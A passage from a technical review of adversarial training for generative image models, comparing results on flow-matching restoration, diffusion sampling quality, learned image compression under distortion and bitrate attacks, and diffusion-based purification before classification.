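*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues, 2026) tested a related defence on models that do take an input. These flow-matching models restore blurred or compressed photographs of faces, and the attacker can alter only the photograph. One model starts from the damaged photograph with some noise added, while the other starts from pure noise and uses the photograph at every step.

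During training, a gradient search looks for perturbations of intermediate states that change the model's predicted direction $v$ as much as possible relative to their own size. The loss then adds a penalty:

$$\lambda\,\max(0,\,g-\tau)^2,\qquad g=\frac{\|v(z+\delta)-v(z)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Here $z$ is the intermediate state and $\tau$ is a threshold. Sensitivity below the threshold is not penalized, so the model can still respond to its input enough to produce a sharp restoration. The model that takes the photograph as input at every step has a second penalty of the same form on its sensitivity to the photograph. Hotegni and colleagues show why the intermediate states matter for the model that starts from the photograph. If the predicted direction has a Lipschitz constant of $\rho$, a change in the photograph can grow by a factor of up to $e^\rho$ by the end, which is 2.7 for $\rho=1$ and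 20 for $\rho=3$.

The attacks targeted the restoration of 3,000 faces, with the same random numbers used before and after each attack. "Amplification" is the change in the restored face divided by the change in the photograph.

| Measure | Starts from photograph, ordinary → robust | Consults photograph, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Average amplification | 0.52 → 0.47 | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| Largest amplification | 1.74 → 1.16 | 0.95 → 0.56 |
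| Change in the output by LPIPS, in thousandths | 15.8 → 11.6 | 2.9 → 1.6 |
| FID without an attack | 37.05 → 40.77 | 40.24 → 57.04 |

Worst-case results improved in both models, but quality on photographs without an attack fell. PSNR on these photographs dropped by 0.31 dB in the model that starts from the photograph and by 2.32 dB in the other. The robust models also had a redesigned network that limits amplification, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the adversarial search.

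The attack was probably weak. It estimated gradients by querying the model, with 20 rounds of two queries each, although a 512-by-512-pixel photograph has almost 800,000 values to change. An attacker with access to the weights could compute exact gradients and might find much larger amplification. Hotegni and colleagues provide independent evidence that making the intermediate steps less sensitive can lower output quality when the training images are clean. Their work is not a replication of the experiments of Briglia and colleagues, because they trained a different kind of model for a different task.

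## Diffusion experiments that test generation quality

Wang and colleagues used almost the same loss as Briglia and colleagues, but they aimed to improve the images a diffusion model generates when it is not under attack. When the training images were clean, their adversarially trained models usually had a better FID than ordinary models, whereas Briglia and colleagues' adversarially trained models had a much worse FID than ordinary models in the main tests.

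### The mismatch between training and sampling

A denoiser trains on real images with noise added, but during sampling it works on its own imperfect outputs. Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023), in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, call this mismatch exposure bias, a term from text generation, where a model trains on correct sentences but then continues its own. Fewer sampling steps make the mismatch worse, because the formula for each step is an approximation that is most accurate when steps are small.

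Ning and colleagues tried to measure how errors build up in ADM, a widely used diffusion network. They added noise to real ImageNet pictures up to a chosen step and had the model remove it. FID was 0.98 after 100 denoising steps, 2.59 after 500 and 3.54 after 1,000. Accumulated error probably explains only part of this increase. A picture with 100 steps of noise keeps most of its content, but after 1,000 steps the model has to generate the whole picture, which would raise FID even if errors did not accumulate.

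They also found that ADM made slightly better images with 300 sampling steps than with 1,000 on four of five datasets, which fits the idea that longer chains accumulate more error. But the differences in FID were at most 0.1, and 1,000 steps were better on the fifth dataset, CelebA.

### Gaussian input perturbation

To prepare the denoiser for its own errors, Ning and colleagues add a second dose of random noise, $\xi$, to the training input:

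$$y_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\varepsilon+\gamma\xi)$$

The network receives $y_t$ but still has to predict only $\varepsilon$. A trained model's errors had an average standard deviation of about 0.2, so they tried values of $\gamma$ up to that size and chose 0.1. The method adds no computation. With 100 sampling steps, it lowered FID from 3.37 to 2.70 on CIFAR-10 and from 14.52 to 5.94 on FFHQ, a set of portraits. FID improved on all five datasets at every number of steps tested.

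In a control experiment, the network received the same noisy inputs but was trained to predict the total noise, rescaled to its usual variance. Its FID on CIFAR-10 at 100 steps was 3.90, worse than with ordinary training. This seems to contradict the case for equivariance, since image quality fell when the target changed with the perturbation.

The contradiction disappears on closer inspection, because the network cannot tell the two doses of noise apart. Both are Gaussian, so the best possible prediction of $\varepsilon$ from $y_t$ is simply the best prediction of the rescaled total noise multiplied by

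$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.01}}\approx 0.995$$

An ideal denoiser trained in this way therefore follows the perturbation just as the control does, but predicts half a percent less noise. Ning and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother prediction function, but the small reduction in predicted noise may be enough to explain the improvement, since it applies at every sampling step. A sampler called ES reduces the predicted noise on purpose. In Wang and colleagues' 20-step tests on CIFAR-10, an unmodified model scored an FID of 5.11 with ES, compared with 7.00 with DDIM and 10.52 with IDDPM, two common samplers.

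### From distributional robustness to a training loss

A sampler's errors need not be Gaussian. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a denoiser that can correct any errors up to a certain size, using distributionally robust optimisation. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Let $q_t$ be the distribution of real images with noise added up to step $t$, and $p_t$ the distribution of the sampler's states at that step. Ordinary training teaches the model to turn $q_{t+1}$ into $q_t$, but the sampler gives it $p_{t+1}$. The bound on the distance between $p_t$ and $q_t$ grows with every sampling step.
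2. The robust version considers all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q_{t+1}$ is at most $\eta_0$, and trains the model to turn the worst of them into $q_t$. If $p_{t+1}$ is one of these distributions, the model learns to correct its own errors.
3. If this worst-case loss is at most $\eta_0$ at every step, and the starting noise is equally close to its correct distribution, then the distribution of finished images is also within $\eta_0$ of the real one. The bound no longer grows with the number of steps.
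4. Moving from $q_{t+1}$ to the worst distribution amounts to shifting each noisy image by some amount that depends on the image and its noise. Nobody knows this shift, but it is probably small, so the training uses the most harmful shift of length up to $\eta$ instead.

The resulting loss is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-\varepsilon-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big\|^2$$

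As in Briglia and colleagues' loss, the target includes the perturbation.

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as mathematically equivalent to the robust problem, but their theorem covers only the loss with the unknown shift, not the last step, which replaces that shift with a worst case. The guarantee also requires the sampler's states to stay within $\eta_0$ of the correct distribution, and they do not report measuring whether they do.

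### Free adversarial training

PGD needs several backward passes through the network to find a perturbation before each update of the weights. Wang and colleagues avoid this cost with "free" adversarial training, a method that other researchers had developed for classifiers:

1. Draw a batch of images, their noise and their denoising steps, and set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Compute the loss. One backward pass gives its gradients with respect to both $\delta$ and the network's weights.
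3. Move $\delta$ by a fixed length $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until the weights have had $K$ updates, where $K$ is 3 or 5.

The first update in each round is ordinary training, because $\delta$ is still zero. Later updates use perturbations of length $\alpha$, then at most $2\alpha$, and so on up to $(K-1)\alpha$. The algorithm has no projection step, so $\alpha$ and $K$ together determine the maximum perturbation size.

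With the same number of weight updates, free training was 2.6 times as fast as three-step PGD, and its samples were of similar or better quality. On CIFAR-10 with 50 DDIM steps, FID was 3.42 for free training and 3.37 for PGD. With 10 steps of DPM-Solver, a sampler designed for short runs, FID was 6.05 for free training and 7.60 for PGD.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained ADM models on clean images, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models with the ordinary loss and the same amount of computation. A third version used Gaussian input perturbation. The table shows some of their FIDs, including both cases in the main results where adversarial training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

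| Data, sampler and steps | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gaussian perturbation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM, 5 | 37.99 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 |
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM, 20 | 10.52 | 10.58 | 7.81 | 6.60 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM, 50 | 4.68 | 4.15 | 4.89 | 3.07 |
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver, 5 | 27.72 | 27.82 | 32.43 | 17.36 |
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver, 50 | 4.24 | 4.15 | 9.68 | 4.34 |
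| ImageNet, IDDPM, 50 | 5.30 | 5.26 | 3.83 | 4.01 |

The main results cover four samplers and five step counts, from 5 to 50, on each dataset. Adversarial training beat ordinary fine-tuning in 38 of these 40 comparisons. With 100 or 200 steps, it did better in 13 of 16 comparisons and was worse by at most 0.12 in the other three. Comparing against ordinary fine-tuning rules out extra training as the cause, which Lee and colleagues' experiment with SRL-VAE could not do.

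The improvement was often largest with few steps, where the mismatch should be worst. With DPM-Solver on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered FID by 38% at 5 steps compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 4.13 to 4.10 at 200 steps. With IDDPM on CIFAR-10, though, it still lowered FID from 3.02 to 2.46 at 200 steps.

The comparison with Gaussian perturbation depends heavily on the sampler. With 50 IDDPM steps the two methods were close, and the Gaussian method did better on ImageNet. But with DDIM on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian model got worse as the number of steps rose, from 4.58 at 20 steps to 8.44 at 200. Ning and colleagues had found an improvement with DDIM at every step count they tried, so Wang and colleagues' version may have been weaker than the original. Another possible cause is that a deterministic sampler never adds fresh noise, so a denoiser that predicts slightly too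 little noise leaves some behind.

FID could hide a loss of variety, so recall is a useful second measure. It measures how much of the real data's variety a model covers, and it never fell by more than 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers only on generated CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on real ones. Accuracy was 91.6% with pictures from the adversarially trained model and 91.0% with pictures from the ordinary one. On ImageNet with DPM-Solver, the Inception Score rose from 24.34 to 26.32 at 5 steps but fell from 41.31 to 39.10 at 50. These measures show no sign of heavy smoothing.

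The method is sensitive to the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with 10 IDDPM steps, FID was 25.48 for $\alpha=0.05$, 15.88 for 0.1 and 27.57 for 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 21.94, so only 0.1 improved on it. The result for 0.05 is odd, because such a small perturbation should give nearly the same model as ordinary training. Reusing each batch several times might do some harm, or the results might vary from run to run. The main results use the best setting from these tests, and ordinary fine-tuning had no comparable setting to tune, so some of the smaller gains may come from tuning.

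### A text-to-image model that needs few steps

A consistency model maps a noisy state directly to the clean image, so it can generate an image in one or a few steps. It learns from a trained diffusion model, which moves a noisy state one step along its path towards a clean image. The consistency model trains to output the same clean image for the states before and after that step. Because the diffusion model's step is only approximate, Wang and colleagues adversarially perturb the state it produces during training. This is an invariance penalty, which suits a consistency model because the model outputs the clean image rather than the noise.

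They trained two latent consistency models with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the teacher, then generated 512×512-pixel images for 30,000 COCO captions.

| Sampling steps | Ordinary FID | Adversarially trained FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.43 | 23.34 |
| 2 | 12.61 | 11.28 |
| 4 | 11.61 | 10.31 |
| 8 | 12.62 | 10.68 |

The pictures also matched their captions at least as well as before, judging by the score from CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture fits a text. At 8 steps, the score was 30.53, compared with 30.47 before.

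In one-step generation, the model receives pure noise and never sees its own output, so tolerance to its own sampling errors cannot explain the 8% improvement. This gain could come from tolerance to the teacher's approximation errors during training, as the theory suggests, or from a more general regularising effect. The improvement is larger at 8 steps, at 15%, so tolerance to sampling errors may also help there.

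### Why the two diffusion studies disagree

Both studies move the noise target along with the perturbation, so equivariance cannot explain why their results differ. The table compares their experiments on clean CIFAR-10 images. The shift is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, when signal and noise are equally strong ($\bar\alpha_t=0.5$).

| | Wang and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues |
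|---|---|---|
| FID, ordinary → adversarial | 3.02 → 2.46 at 200 steps | 7.2 → 28.68 at 1,000 steps |
| Size of the shift | At most 0.007 | About 0.36 |
| Target for the perturbed input | True noise plus the shift | The model's own prediction plus the shift |
| Perturbed loss | Replaces the ordinary loss | Added to the ordinary loss |
| Start of adversarial training | A finished model | Random weights |
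| Sampling steps tested | 5 to 200 | 300 to 1,000 |

**Perturbation size** is the most likely explanation. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $K=5$, Wang and colleagues train on perturbations with a maximum length of 0.4. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is less than one brightness level per value. Briglia and colleagues' perturbations are about 50 times as large halfway through the noise range and about three times as large near the end of generation. The theory predicts that larger perturbations erase more real detail.

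The available tests only partly support this. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results much worse at 10 steps, but at 50 steps FID only rose from 3.34 to 3.42. Even the larger setting was far below the other study's perturbation size, and nobody has published a test of either loss at that size.

**Loss weighting** probably matters less by itself. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, Briglia and colleagues multiply their penalty by about 0.7, so a given squared error counts for slightly less than in Wang and colleagues' loss. Their penalty is strong because the shifts are large. With these settings, the toy denoiser would lose about 8% of its slope at that step under Briglia and colleagues' loss and less than 1% under Wang and colleagues'. Briglia and colleagues did find more smoothing at higher weights, but they compared the pictures by eye.

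The different training targets could also matter. Wang and colleagues train the denoiser to recover the true image from the perturbed input. Briglia and colleagues' penalty only requires the perturbed prediction to agree with the unperturbed one, and a denoiser can satisfy it by giving the same blurred image for both inputs. This is conjecture, because neither group ran a comparison that changed only the target.

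**The number of sampling steps** explains some of the gap. Briglia and colleagues' adversarially trained model beat their ordinary one at 300 and 500 steps and did worse only at 1,000. Wang and colleagues did not test 1,000 steps, but their models' advantage also shrank in several tests as the number of steps rose. At 200 steps, however, their models were at worst slightly behind the control, and nothing in their results suggests that FID would rise fourfold by 1,000 steps.

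Fine-tuning is a less likely explanation. When Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch, the adversarial version was behind the ordinary one for the first 100,000 updates but clearly ahead by 200,000. This is a single comparison with 50 DDIM steps, but it shows that adversarial training can improve clean quality without starting from a trained model. Briglia and colleagues tested a late start to adversarial training only on noisy CelebA images, so their results cannot show whether fine-tuning would have avoided the loss of quality on clean data.

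Baseline strength does not explain the direction of the difference. Briglia and colleagues' ordinary model had an FID of 7.2, while Ning and colleagues reached 2.99 with ADM at the same number of steps. A weaker baseline should be easier to improve, yet adversarial training made it worse. The weaker baseline may instead mean that Briglia and colleagues' models needed more training. Adversarial models learn more slowly at first, and longer training restored some detail in the bedroom pictures, so part of the loss may be temporary, though no published FIDs test this.

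The small perturbations that seem to protect image quality may also give little protection against an attacker. Wang and colleagues put "Better Adversarial Robustness" in their title but report no test against an attack, as Briglia and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues' models learned to correct shifts of less than one brightness level per value on CIFAR-10, and the results don't show how the models would respond to larger shifts. Training the same network with a range of perturbation sizes, then measuring both clean FID and the damage from an adaptive attack, would show whether any size improves both.

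## Tests inside working systems: image compression and the cleaning of attacked images

Generative models used for image compression and image classification produce results that can be measured. A compression model has to reproduce its input image using as few bits as possible, while a purifier has to clean an attacked image well enough for a classifier to recognise it. Researchers have adversarially trained models for both tasks, and some also measured how much the training worsens performance on images that haven't been attacked.

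### How a learned codec works and how it fails

A learned codec is an autoencoder that writes its latent to a file. The encoder rounds every number in the latent and stores the rounded numbers using a probability model that the decoder shares. A number with probability $p$ under that model takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so expected values are cheap and surprising ones are expensive. Training minimises

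$$R+\lambda D$$

where $R$ is the number of bits, $D$ is the error in the decoded picture and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Developers usually train a separate network for each of several values of $\lambda$ and plot PSNR against bits per pixel. This rate-distortion curve shows how well the codec works on clean pictures.

An attacker can target either term. A distortion attack ruins the decoded picture, while a bitrate attack can leave the picture intact but push the latent towards improbable values, which makes the file larger and wastes storage or bandwidth.

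Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, tried distortion attacks on eight codecs, using the Kodak set of 24 photographs. They capped the mean squared perturbation at 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 brightness levels, or a PSNR of 40 dB between the clean and attacked photographs. They measured how much the codec amplified the perturbation:

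$$\Delta\text{PSNR}=\text{PSNR}_{\text{in}}-\text{PSNR}_{\text{out}}$$

The first PSNR compares the two input photographs, and the second compares their reconstructions. A codec that copied the perturbation exactly would score 0, and every 10 dB above that is a tenfold increase in squared error. The codecs tended to suppress random noise, but they amplified the optimised perturbations by 10 to 21 dB. Higher-quality settings did worse, which Chen and Ma attribute to these settings keeping more of the input's information, including the perturbation.

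Attacks aimed at file size can increase it by far more than a few per cent. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, attacked eight codecs, giving different weights to raising the bitrate and distorting the image. An attack aimed only at bitrate drove a 2022 codec to 20 bits per pixel. The codecs in this study normally use less than 1, and an uncompressed colour photograph uses 24.

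Wu and colleagues traced most of this growth to the hyperprior, a small extra code that the decoder uses to estimate the likely values in the latent. When they replaced the attacked hyperprior features with those of the clean picture, the file shrank from 20.0 to 3.6 bits per pixel. In a 2018 codec, the same replacement reduced the file from 13.7 to 0.8 bits per pixel. Under distortion attacks, the largest amplification came from a type of decoder layer that rescales each value according to the others at the same position.

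### Adversarial fine-tuning of codecs

Chen and Ma started from finished codecs and fine-tuned each one on 1,000 batches of eight image patches:

1. Start from random noise and optimise it for 300 steps, so that the decoded patches change as much as possible within the budget.
2. Compress and decode the attacked patches.
3. Update the encoder and decoder to reduce $R+\lambda D$, where $D$ compares the output with the attacked patch.

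The attack took about 22 seconds per batch on one graphics card, or six hours in total.

The choice of target in step 3 affects quality on clean images. The toy autoencoder erased faint detail because its target was the clean image. If the target is instead the attacked image, a model that copies its input perfectly has no error under any attack, so robustness and accurate reconstruction need not conflict. They then conflict only over file size, because storing the perturbation takes bits.

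The results fit this reasoning. With a training budget of 0.0001, the rate-distortion curve on clean photographs roughly matched the original codec's. With a budget of 0.001, about 8 brightness levels, the codec became more robust but performed significantly worse on clean photographs, especially at high bitrates. Every fine-tuning patch carried visible noise at this larger budget, so the codec may have adapted to noisy pictures and become worse at compressing clean ones.

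Chen and Ma also tested an alternative, geometric self-ensembling, which leaves the codec unchanged. The sender flips and rotates the photograph into eight orientations, compresses and decodes each one, and keeps the version closest to the input. The file needs only a short index so the decoder can undo the change of orientation, but encoding takes several times as long. The table gives ΔPSNR (lower is better) for attacks at 0.0001, with codecs named after their first author and year.

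| Codec | No defence | Self-ensembling | Adversarial fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Ballé 2018 | 13.8 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Minnen 2018 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Cheng 2020 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

Fine-tuning did better on three of the four codecs, though on Cheng 2020 the difference was tiny. The figures for self-ensembling may be too favourable, because the attack Chen and Ma describe optimises against a single pass through the codec. An attacker who optimised for all eight orientations together might do more damage. Even with both defences, the codecs amplified the squared perturbation about seven- or eightfold, so they were less fragile but not robust.

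Resizing the image or reducing its number of brightness levels before compression also weakened the attack, but it damaged clean images so much that the total loss was about as large as with no defence, or larger.

Adversarial fine-tuning also helped when there was no attacker. People often save, edit and share the same picture repeatedly, which can compress it many times. After 50 rounds of compression, an ordinary learned codec produced severe distortions that looked much like those from an attack. The adversarially fine-tuned codec greatly reduced them, while self-ensembling helped only a little. Diffusion samplers similarly work on their own earlier states, and there too, tolerance to small errors improved the result.

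### Adding a teacher

Cao, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Prior Knowledge Distillation for Robust Image Compression*, combined adversarial training with distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. They trained a teacher codec without adversarial examples, penalizing the gradients of its latent and its bitrate with respect to the input. They then trained a second codec on a mixture of clean pictures, distortion attacks and bitrate attacks, requiring it to use about as many bits for each picture as the teacher used for the clean original.

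The attack budget was 0.0005, or about 5.7 brightness levels if Cao and colleagues average the squared perturbation as Chen and Ma do. These are the results on Kodak for one low-bitrate setting:

| Version | Clean bits per pixel | Clean PSNR | PSNR under distortion attack | Bits per pixel under bitrate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original codec | 0.498 | 33.0 dB | 22.4 dB | 0.916 |
| Teacher | 0.432 | 32.3 dB | 25.9 dB | 0.723 |
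| Full method | 0.432 | 32.1 dB | 28.4 dB | 0.682 |

Clean PSNR fell by 0.9 dB overall, but the files also became 13% smaller. Smaller files normally mean lower PSNR, so the change in size may explain part of the drop. The teacher and the full method are easier to compare because their clean files are the same size. Adversarial training with the teacher's guidance added 2.5 dB under attack and lowered clean PSNR by only about 0.2 dB. More than half of the total gain under attack came from the gradient penalty, which requires no attacks during training.

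Cao and colleagues also report a PSNR up to 5 dB higher than that of Chen and Ma's method at high bitrates. Longer training may explain some of this lead, because Cao and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and Chen and Ma's procedure uses only 1,000 batches.

### Training against both kinds of attack

Chen and Ma fine-tuned only against distortion attacks, which may leave a codec vulnerable to bitrate attacks, which inflate file size. Wu and colleagues tested this by training separate versions of each codec on distortion attacks alone, bitrate attacks alone, and random mixtures of the two. Each table cell gives the average increase in bits per pixel and then in squared error, across several kinds of attack.

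| Codec | No defence | Trained on distortion attacks | Trained on bitrate attacks | Trained on mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2018 | 1.66 / 522 | 1.09 / 87 | 0.31 / 296 | 0.35 / 100 |
| Minnen 2018 | 8.52 / 649 | 3.75 / 76 | 0.38 / 158 | 0.51 / 90 |
| Cai 2022 | 7.64 / 311 | 6.87 / 258 | 0.27 / 144 | 0.38 / 88 |
| Zou 2022 | 12.50 / 180 | 2.62 / 92 | 0.41 / 130 | 0.38 / 92 |

Training on distortion attacks left most of these codecs open to bitrate attacks. Training on mixtures of the two protected against both, but adversarial training worsened the clean rate-distortion curve of all eight codecs to some degree. Chen and Ma found that clean performance survives, but they too saw it fall at a budget of 0.001, which is the budget Wu and colleagues used. The size of the perturbation is therefore the most likely reason for the difference, as it was for the two diffusion studies.

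Online updating avoids this loss because it does not change the codec. Before compressing a picture, the sender adjusts its pixels by gradient descent to lower $R+\lambda D$, which undoes much of the attack. This protected most codecs about as well as adversarial training, or slightly better. It was unstable on the two codecs that cover all bitrates with one network, and it adds an optimisation to every encoding. The attacks targeted the codec alone, so these tests do not cover an attacker who anticipates the update.

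An attacker may not know which quality setting a website will use. When Wu and colleagues optimised one picture against six settings at once, the average squared error for Ballé 2016 rose by 119 instead of 2,158. The newest codec they tested dates from 2023, and later designs may behave differently.

### Cleaning a picture before classification

A purifier is a generative model that cleans images before they reach a classifier. Its developers can leave the classifier unchanged, which takes less computation than retraining a large one. DiffPure (2022), the best-known diffusion purifier, adds noise to a CIFAR-10 image up to step 100 of 1,000, then removes the noise with an ordinary diffusion model. The added noise is meant to drown out the adversarial perturbation. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the image.

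A purifier succeeds if the classifier then classifies the purified image correctly. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) explicitly requires the classifier to give the same output for the purified image as for the clean original, but doesn't require the two images to match. High accuracy after purification is therefore not evidence of good image quality.

### How the early robustness figures shrank

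DiffPure's reported robustness fell as attacks improved. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, compared several evaluations on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gradient that treats the purifier as if it changed nothing | 81.4% |
| Original evaluation from 2022 | 71.3% |
| Re-evaluation by Lee and Kim in 2023 | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 45.8% |

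The attack computes the exact gradient through every denoising step, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them so that the computation fits in memory. It runs 200 steps of PGD and averages each gradient over 20 noise draws. Doubling either number made no meaningful difference.

Much of the remaining robustness comes from the purifier's random numbers. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked a similar purifier with 40 steps of PGD, which left accuracy at 71.9%. Averaging the attack over noise draws lowered accuracy to 59.3%. When they gave the attacker the exact random numbers the purifier would use, accuracy fell to 23.7%.

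Averaging does not close this gap because it finds a perturbation that works against the average purifier, while the test uses a single draw. The best attack directions for two draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and the averaged attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best direction for the test draw.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They consider the attack with known random numbers realistic if the attacker learns the random-number generator's seed. If the seed stays secret, the randomness is a real obstacle to a single attempt, but an attacker who can submit the picture repeatedly gets new random numbers each time and needs only one success.

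### Adversarial training of purifiers

*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned two purifiers, a GAN and an autoencoder. The system corrupts the picture with random noise and missing patches, and the purifier then restores it. During fine-tuning, the purifier receives attacked pictures and minimises its original loss plus 0.1 times the error of a frozen classifier on its output. The purifier may keep some of the perturbation as long as the classifier still labels the picture correctly.

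Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 59.6% to 72.9% with the GAN and from 44.7% to 59.2% with the autoencoder. But Li and colleagues report that AutoAttack can be weaker than PGD with averaging against defences that use random numbers. When Lin and colleagues used 20-step PGD with averaging and an L2 budget, the version with their best corruption method gained less than six points.

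Clean accuracy also rose in that test, from 84.2% to 90.0%. This gain probably comes from the classifier's error signal, which trains the purifier to restore the features the classifier uses. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on clean images gave the best clean accuracy, while fine-tuning on attacked images gave the best robustness.

Lin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a diffusion purifier in this way, but generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds with the GAN. They therefore proposed a different diffusion purifier in a separate paper.

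Li and colleagues made diffusion purifiers affordable to train by attacking a single denoising step instead of the whole chain. Their Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model, ADBM, trains on states that contain a shrinking share of the perturbation $\delta$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\varepsilon+c_t\delta),\qquad c_t=\frac{r_t}{r_T^2},\qquad r_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

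Here $T$ is the step at which cleaning starts, and $r_t$ is the ratio of noise to signal at step $t$. The state contains the whole perturbation at step $T$ and none of it at step 0. The denoiser learns to predict $\varepsilon+c_t\delta$, so it learns to remove the perturbation along with the noise. This is another case of equivariance. Three steps of PGD choose $\delta$ to maximise the classifier's error on the denoiser's estimate of the clean image from $x_t$.

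Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), by Liu and colleagues, also uses a classifier to find the perturbation, but then changes the perturbation's values to resemble Gaussian noise. The program draws a random Gaussian sample and replaces the largest value in the perturbation with the largest value in the sample, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The result keeps the pattern of the attack but has the distribution of values that the denoiser is built to handle. The program mixes it with ordinary noise, and the denoiser has to recover the clean image.

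The next table compares the purifiers before and after adversarial training, using PGD averaged over noise draws.

| Purifier and attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GAN with AToP, CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 1 | 84.2% → 90.0% | 63.1% → 68.8% |
| Diffusion with ADBM, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.5% → 91.9% | 42.2% → 47.7% |
| Diffusion with ADDT, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.3% → 89.9% | 48.9% → 55.8% |
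| Diffusion with ADDT, ImageNet, 4/255 | 80.3% → 80.2% | 35.3% → 35.8% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are real but modest. The gain on ImageNet is half a point on 1,024 images, which could be chance. The ImageNet test took about a week on eight graphics cards, which helps explain why weak evaluations were common.

ADBM did worse than adversarial training of the classifier itself against the attack used in training, but much better against other attacks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the strongest adversarially trained classifier scored 70.7% at 8/255, but only 29.0% against an L2 attack and 8.5% against an attack that limits the sum of all changes. ADBM scored 63.3% and 49.6% against the last two attacks.

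The choice of perturbation mattered in both diffusion studies. When Li and colleagues chose perturbations to maximise the denoiser's own loss, average accuracy over three kinds of attack was 50.1%, barely above DiffPure's 49.1%. Maximising the classifier's error instead raised it to 53.5%. Liu and colleagues found no gain at 8/255 from perturbations that maximise squared error. Perturbations that most degrade the denoised image are evidently a poor substitute for ones that fool a classifier. The reverse may also be true, so a purifier trained on perturbations that fool a classifier may not resist attacks on image quality.

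A more recent purifier focuses even more on classification. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a version that first builds attacks against the whole purifier-classifier system, then fine-tunes the purifier to minimise classification error on them. The fine-tuning loss has no term that rewards a faithful or realistic image.

### Image quality and FID

Liu and colleagues did measure what their training does to generation. They generated new CIFAR-10 images from the fine-tuned models and computed FID:

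| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 |
| Fine-tuned on clean images | 3.50 |
| ADDT | 5.19 |
| ADDT without the Gaussian mapping | 13.61 |

The ADDT paper describes image quality after ADDT as comparable to the original model's, but FID was 48% higher than in the control, which had ordinary fine-tuning. The control shows that extra training alone explains only a small part of the loss in quality.

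The last row suggests another reason why Briglia and colleagues lost so much quality on clean data. Without the mapping, the perturbation has a cap on each value, and PGD tends to push many values to that cap. The denoiser then trains on noise that never occurs during generation. Briglia and colleagues also capped each value separately, whereas Wang and colleagues limited the length of each step. If removing the mapping also changed the perturbation's strength, that could explain some of the difference in FID. Nobody has tried the mapping with either of the other two losses.

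FID is of little use for judging how well the purifier does its main job. Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 pictures further from their clean originals. The average L2 distance rose from 1.1 to 3.6, and SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.80. FID between the purified and clean sets still improved, which fits the idea that a purifier produces a realistic picture without recovering the original.

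But FID did not track robustness. The table covers three ways of running the same ordinary diffusion model. Accuracy is measured against an attacker who knows the random numbers. The FIDs are much lower than usual because Liu and Wei computed them from a different layer of Inception.

| Purifier | Starting step | FID | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, random denoising | 100 | 0.140 | 23.7% |
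| Adds noise, random denoising | 150 | 0.139 | 35.3% |
| Adds noise, deterministic denoising | 100 | 0.145 | 10.9% |
| Denoises without adding noise first | 20 | 0.150 | 3.5% |
| Denoises without adding noise first | 150 | 0.201 | 43.0% |

The most robust purifier had the worst FID of these five. Purifiers that compressed small differences between inputs more strongly were more robust. With fixed random numbers, the standard purifier shrank a cloud of slightly different inputs to about a quarter of its radius. FID cannot detect this compression because it does not measure how each output changes with its input. Liu and Wei did not test adversarially trained purifiers, so their results do not show whether FID would track the changes that such training makes.

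### What carries over to open-ended generation

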